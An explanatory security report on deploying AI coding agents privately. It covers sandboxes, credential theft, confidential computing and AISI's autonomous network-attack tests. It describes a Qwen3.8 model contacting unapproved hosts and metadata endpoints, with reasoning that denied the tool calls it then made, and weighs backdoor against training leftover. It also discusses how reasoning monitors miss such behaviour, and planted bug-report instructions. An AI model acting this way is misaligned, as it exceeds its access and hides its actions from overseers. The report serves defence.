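| Cohere | The start of the model's own command | 23% to 36% of completions contacted the address where cloud machines fetch temporary keys |
| Check Point | The recorded upload command, cut off before the destination | 52 different destinations in 64 completions |
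| Zenity | The start of a command, under varied prompts | The Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models |
| Forum AI | A web page that falsely refused access to Qwen3.8-27B | 74 of 512 runs contacted the Alibaba proxy |
| Public sandbox test | Fresh runs | Invented addresses in 5 of 20 Flash-Next runs and 3 of 20 Qwen3.8-27B runs; no uploads in 170 runs |

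The 170 runs without an upload are too few to contradict Cohere. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a group would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In Forum AI's test, all 74 invented addresses followed the same template and none contained any part of the page the model had asked for, so the 14.5% figure isn't a rate of data theft.

Forum AI also found the neurons behind the behaviour. Switching them off while the model was reasoning made no clear difference, with 17 of 128 runs contacting the proxy compared with 14 before. Switching them off as the model wrote the address stopped the requests. The model seems to plan only to try a cache or a mirror, then fills in the Alibaba address from memory.

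### Backdoor or training leftover

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted on purpose. Alternatively, Alibaba may have trained the model in an environment where it could upload files to Alibaba's storage or fetch pages through Alibaba's proxy, and the behaviour persisted after training.

The evidence suggests that the addresses are more likely left over from training than planted deliberately. The dates in the addresses that Vals AI found fall in a period when the models may have been in reinforcement-learning training. The developer of a blocking tool examined 187 controlled requests and found that none of their addresses had appeared in the conversation, which suggests that the model had memorised them. Models also reproduce addresses that nobody had a motive to plant. The blog int8 made an older model, Qwen3.5-9B, complete 100,000 download commands, and it named OpenAI's address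 about as often as Alibaba Cloud's. Zenity calls the behaviour a benign training artefact, and Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that researchers consulted by TechCrunch also consider a leftover more likely.

The attempted upload would also have been a poor way to steal data. It contained a test string instead of the company's files, and Le Recul found that the storage address didn't exist. Somebody who had planted a backdoor would presumably have sent useful data to a working address.

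Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Check Point's 52 destinations count against a backdoor with one fixed address. But as Wes points out, its replays begin after the model has started a tool call, so they can't show why the model started one or how often it would. Qwen3.6 and 3.7 don't show the behaviour, so something changed in Qwen3.8, but either explanation would predict that. None of these tests can rule out a separate backdoor with an untried trigger. Alibaba could largely settle the question about the upload by publishing the relevant training records, if they show the same commands and addresses.

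Even if this behavior is only a leftover, anybody who registered the missing storage address could receive whatever later copies of the model sent there. If a proxy that now refuses these requests began to answer them, its operator could plant instructions in the replies. Wes doesn't call the behavior a backdoor, but because of these risks recommends withholding broad authority from the model until somebody has investigated further.

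### Why the block worked either way

Cohere's closed sandbox would have stopped a deliberate backdoor and unintended leftover behavior equally well, so a company that blocks outbound traffic doesn't have to decide whether Alibaba acted in bad faith.

Reading the model's reasoning would have been a much poorer safeguard. In Cohere's trace, the model ruled out tool calls in its reasoning and then made them. In Forum AI's 74 runs, the reasoning never mentioned Alibaba, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed all of them. In another 47 cases, the model sent the full address of the page it was reading to a public page-fetching service. Most of these would have been noticed, because the model named the service in its reasoning beforehand in 42 of them.

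A blocklist of Alibaba addresses also works badly. When Forum AI tried to remove the behaviour from the model, the requests returned in other forms, such as a download command typed into the shell, and the repair took three rounds. A harness can do better by blocking requests to any host that hasn't appeared in the user's messages or a tool's output, though an attacker could get past this by putting an address in a bug report.

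On a rented cloud machine, the firewall at the edge of the company's network can't block requests to 169.254.169.254, because they never cross it. The address belongs to a service that the cloud provider offers to each machine. Cohere's prefilled model contacted it in up to 36% of completions, which Cohere interprets as attempts to obtain credentials, although its sandbox had none to return. A company that runs a private agent in a rented cloud account has to block the address on the machine itself or make sure that the machine has no useful credentials to give out.

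The company should also set an alert for each refused connection, as Owen recommends. An agent repairing an invoice calculation has no reason to contact cloud storage in Beijing, and staff could use the log to find which run to examine.

### Whether a provider avoids these risks

When a customer rents the whole agent, the provider's staff choose the harness's packages, respond to incidents like the one at LiteLLM and load the model files. The customer is still responsible for any build packages, skills and MCP servers it adds.

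According to Unit 42, every major language model service, including ChatGPT and Grok, is built on open-source software. Providers also have their own suppliers. Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI laboratories, confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it.

Renting an open-weight model doesn't change how it behaves. If the software company rented Qwen3.8 from an American host and kept the sandbox on its own network, the host would return the same tool call, and the company's sandbox would run it. The upload would then leave the company's network unless the company's firewall blocked it.

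Closed models can also learn unwanted behaviour from their training data, because their developers use public web pages too, but customers have fewer ways to detect it. Forum AI could switch off parts of Qwen3.8 because Alibaba had published the weights, and Microsoft's scanner also needs the weights. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT has to rely on the provider to run such tests and report the results. The public record probably makes open-weight models look worse by comparison, because more people can search them for faults.

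When somebody finds a fault in a hosted model, the provider can replace the model for everyone. Alibaba could publish corrected weights, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so each owner would have to learn about the new version, test it and install it.

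## What a broken container or a compromised host gives away

Much of the advice so far has been to confine risky things, such as an unfamiliar package or a command the model has written, to a sandbox. A sandbox protects the host, the machine it runs on, from the agent's commands, but it doesn't protect the agent from the host. Programs in a container are ordinary processes on the host, so the host's administrator can list them, read their memory and open their files. Anyone who takes over the host with malware can do the same.

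### What each kind of sandbox relies on

Programs request files, memory and network connections from the operating system's kernel through system calls. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel an attacker inside can reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox uses the operating system's own rules. Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux start a program with access to only some files and, if the user wishes, no network. A container, such as one run by Docker, goes further and gives programs their own view of files, processes and network interfaces, so they seem to have a machine to themselves. In both cases programs still use the host's kernel, and a flaw in it can let an attacker out.

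Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host, so an attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor to get out.

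Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only as long as the session. Nothing runs on the user's machine, so the sandbox is there to protect Anthropic's systems and its other customers.

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, inside a Seatbelt or Bubblewrap sandbox. Its commands can read files but can write only in the project's folder and, by default, cannot use the network. Anthropic says this cut permission requests by 84%. The weak point is a program outside the sandbox that decides whether to apply these rules to each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can let a command run without them. Anthropic fixed three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust it.

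Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine. The machine can access the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder, and nothing else on the computer. At first the harness ran inside it too, so Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, so a malicious one would now run directly on the user's computer.

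Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and Linux's system-call filter have all been dependable, but a proxy it wrote itself failed and let files out through an approved address.

Strong isolation also hides the agent from the company's security software. On a laptop, Cowork's virtual machine appears to such software as a single process, and the software can't inspect the activity inside it. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but they can't watch it live. If the software company puts its build-repair agent in a virtual machine, the machine should send its logs to the central server while the commands are running.

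### What stronger isolation costs

Speed is the usual argument for a lighter sandbox. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, point out that a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so waiting a few hundred milliseconds before each one causes a noticeable delay. Their tool, Sandlock, needs no administrator rights. It gives the Linux kernel fixed rules about files and ports, and a supervisor program outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on circumstances, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular host.

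Sandlock's threat model assumes that the code inside may belong to an attacker, but that the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent's harness are trustworthy. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, attackers with administrator rights on the machine, attacks that exhaust the kernel's resources, and side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing. They recommend a small virtual machine instead where hostile customers share a machine.

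On an ordinary Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time a trivial command took, and the whole run was about 44 times faster than with Docker. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while in Docker it reached about 76% of its unconfined speed. Sandlock also passed ten checks of whether it blocked and allowed actions according to its rules, but none of them tested an attempt to break out. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

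The start-up times below are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures.

| Sandbox | What has to work for the agent to stay inside | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Host's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap | Host's kernel | 30 ms |
| Docker container | Host's kernel and the container software | 300 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor, backed by the host's kernel | 200 ms |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | Hypervisor and processor | 100 ms |

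These differences hardly matter for the build-repair agent. Starting a new Firecracker machine for every tool call would add four seconds to a 40-call repair, and nobody is waiting at a screen. The company can therefore use the virtual machine, and could run Sandlock inside it for finer control, such as removing network access after the packages are installed and before the tests run.

Ordinary containers sometimes fail to protect the host. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, fixed three flaws that could let a malicious container take over its host. In January 2026, OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-24763, a flaw in its own code for running commands in Docker. Configuration mistakes can have the same effect, and Deng and colleagues warn that they frequently let restricted OpenClaw sessions use sensitive tools on the host.

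The damage from a sandbox escape depends on what else is on the machine. If the sandbox runs alone on its host, the attacker gains little beyond the repository copy they already had. If the harness and its passwords are on the same host, the attacker gets those too.

### When someone else controls the host

Deng and colleagues also assume that the host's operating system and the model server can be trusted, which is normal in research on agents. The defences they study therefore offer little help once malware or a dishonest administrator controls either one. In the private design described earlier, the loss depends on which machine the attacker controls.

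| Machine | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox host | Repository copy, build logs, test data | The repair, and the results sent back to the model |
| Harness | Prompts, session history, stored memory, keys in its configuration | Standing instructions, memory and every tool call |
| Model server | Prompts from all its users, the weights | The model's replies, or the model file itself |
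| Credential proxy | Repository token | Any request to the code server |

A compromised harness is the worst case, because it gives the attacker control of the agent's tools as well as its history. The attacker's instructions can also persist in the agent's stored notes, which it reloads at the start of each session. If a company cleans the machine and then restores the notes from a recent backup, it may restore those instructions too.

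Theft of the weights of a public model such as Qwen does no harm, since anyone can download them. The theft is more serious if the company has trained the model further on its own code, because models can repeat parts of their training data. An attacker could also swap the model file for one that writes vulnerable code. Staff would detect the swap if they compared the file with the approved copy on another machine. On the model server itself, an attacker who controls the server can fake the result.

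Disk encryption is little help in any of these cases, because a running machine has already unlocked its disks. An insider doesn't need malware either, because the administrator of the harness can read the session history. Somebody else should therefore run the log server that records who opened it.

### Malware that collects agents' keys

An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords, keys and browser sessions and sends them to a thief. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reported that an infostealer had taken an OpenClaw user's configuration, including the user's email address, workspace location and Gateway token. The Hacker News (2026) adds that it also took a file of cryptographic keys and `soul.md`, which describes how the agent should behave.

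The thief could use the Gateway token to connect to the agent remotely, but only if the agent's port was open to the internet. The device's private key was more useful because, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, a thief could use it to get past the checks that recognise a trusted device, and possibly into cloud services linked to the device.

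Hudson Rock thought the malware was looking for ordinary secrets and took the agent's files by accident. It predicted that thieves would soon build tools to steal such files. By October, thieves were at least targeting coding assistants deliberately. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Symantec that new versions of the Aoki malware take keys and tokens from assistants including Claude and Gemini. A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) described Check Point's findings on Aokigahara, which targets Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot along with cloud accounts. The two names may well refer to the same malware.

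Keys for AI services are still a small part of what thieves collect. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) gives figures from the cloud security company Wiz, which studied secrets found on infected machines. Amazon cloud keys made up 46%, Google Cloud keys 13%, GitHub and similar access tokens about 10%, and AI platforms about 5%. The GitHub share is the main worry for the build-repair agent, because a repository token gives access to the code. Wiz also describes malware called Miasma that attacks build servers through hijacked packages, without phishing.

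Moving the agent to a cloud provider doesn't solve this, because staff still log in from their own computers. In August, Anthropic warned that infostealers were copying logged-in Claude sessions from browsers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Warning*). A stolen session lets the thief skip the password and the second login check, since the user has already passed both. In a private deployment, the thief would usually also need access to the company's network, though malware on a laptop connected to the VPN already has that access.

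### How far one stolen token reaches

Suppose the company gives its agent a token that can change 30 repositories and is valid for 90 days. What a thief gains depends on where the company keeps the token.

| Where the token is | Who can copy it | What an attacker in the sandbox can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the sandbox | Any command the agent runs, or anyone who controls the host | Change 30 repositories from anywhere, for up to 90 days |
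| On the host, outside the sandbox | Malware or an insider on the host, or an attacker who breaks out | Nothing with the token, until they break out |
| Behind a proxy on another machine | Only someone who breaks into the proxy's machine | Send requests about one repository, for as long as they hold the sandbox |

If a repair takes 20 minutes and the company destroys the sandbox afterwards, the proxy reduces the exposure from 30 repositories for three months to one repository for 20 minutes. Keeping the token on the host is better than putting it in the sandbox, but one infostealer on that host removes that benefit. A token that expires after an hour would help in every row. Cowork similarly gives each virtual machine a limited session token, which the user can cancel without losing their own login.

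Red Hat has tested the proxy arrangement with Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, using an open-source program called OpenShell. OpenShell adds the keys and also identifies which program is making a connection, so a rule can allow the agent's own software to contact GitHub but block the same request from a download tool the agent has started. Red Hat calls this an early validation, and it isn't yet part of a product.

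The sandbox holds the source code, so Red Hat's claim that a compromised agent would have "nothing to exfiltrate" is too strong. The demonstration also passes the sandbox the worker's key for Anthropic's task queue (the environment key), which a hijacked command might be able to read.

Anthropic offers two ways to limit the damage. Customers can create a separate environment for each level of trust, so that each key gives access to only one queue. Each task can also carry its own secret, which the worker uses in place of the environment key. A thief who has only the environment key can't read the agent's stored memory, because that requires the task's secret.

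### Hiding the work from the host

A company that rents its servers can't rule out malware or a dishonest administrator on the provider's side. Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload from both. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the host's operating system and hypervisor can access only encrypted data. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent graphics processors offer similar protection for the model.

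Remote attestation lets the customer check what is running in the protected machine and whether the machine is protected at all. Encryption alone doesn't reveal either. Attestation works roughly as follows.

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The server returns the fingerprint and the number, signed with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
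4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
5. If both match, the customer sends the prompts or the repository token over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

If the model provider offered this, a split deployment could use it to keep prompts from the provider's staff. The fingerprint shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. A protected machine would be just as vulnerable to a flaw like Ollama's memory leak or to an instruction planted in a bug report.

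In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on these systems. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000. Intel's and AMD's encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and eventually work out secret keys, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report that a machine is protected. The researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection, which depends on the main processor. A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 to attack servers with older memory.

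Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security reduces the risk. These answers are reasonable for a company that keeps its servers in its own locked room, but less satisfying for a customer who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, whose technicians can open the server.

Malware can't attach a device to a memory slot, so confidential computing is still useful against someone who has taken over only the host's software. Attestation is less reliable, because an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and pass the server off as a protected machine at a provider. So customers need other evidence of where the machine is, such as a list of the provider's own processors.

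### How much an internal network still protects

The private design depends on it being hard for an attacker who has taken one machine to reach the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed.

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for the models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. The models had to work out and test their own ways in, and they built tools to do so. The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five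 hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

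The new test favoured the attacker in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. A set-up error also gave the models access to more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. But the network was smaller than most and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in.

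The set-up error makes the test a poor guide to breaking in from outside but more relevant here, because someone who has hijacked the build-repair agent also starts inside the network. That attacker would see much less of the network, though. In the private design, the sandbox can connect only to the package mirror, the credential proxy, the name resolver and the log server, so the attacker would have to find a flaw in one of those four. Nobody has published a test of a model against a segment that small. Even on Zero Energy, a model that succeeds only about 80% of the time could have succeeded in all twelve runs.

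The absence of defenders probably matters most. At the median speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. Alerts for every refused connection can help a great deal, but somebody on call has to read them that night, because they are of little use by Monday.

Real attackers mostly don't need original research yet. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Promptly patching internal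 machines and removing old passwords from them would therefore stop many current attacks.

After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and applying patches within hours. A private deployment makes it easier to limit exposure. Patching that quickly is harder for a small company than for a cloud provider, and internal servers now need it too, including any model server that still accepts requests without a login.

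OpenAI's safeguards keep most people from using Astra this way, but anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy result by about June 2027. AISI cautions that its earlier comparisons don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

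A closed network makes such an attack harder, because a model on the attacker's own computer needs the result of each command to choose the next one and can't receive those results without an outbound path. But a private deployment already has a model inside, so an attacker could describe the goal in a bug report and leave the company's own agent to work out the steps. Today's smaller open-weight models would probably fail at this. The danger will grow each time the company installs a more capable model, so the company should repeat its tests of what the sandbox can reach before each upgrade.
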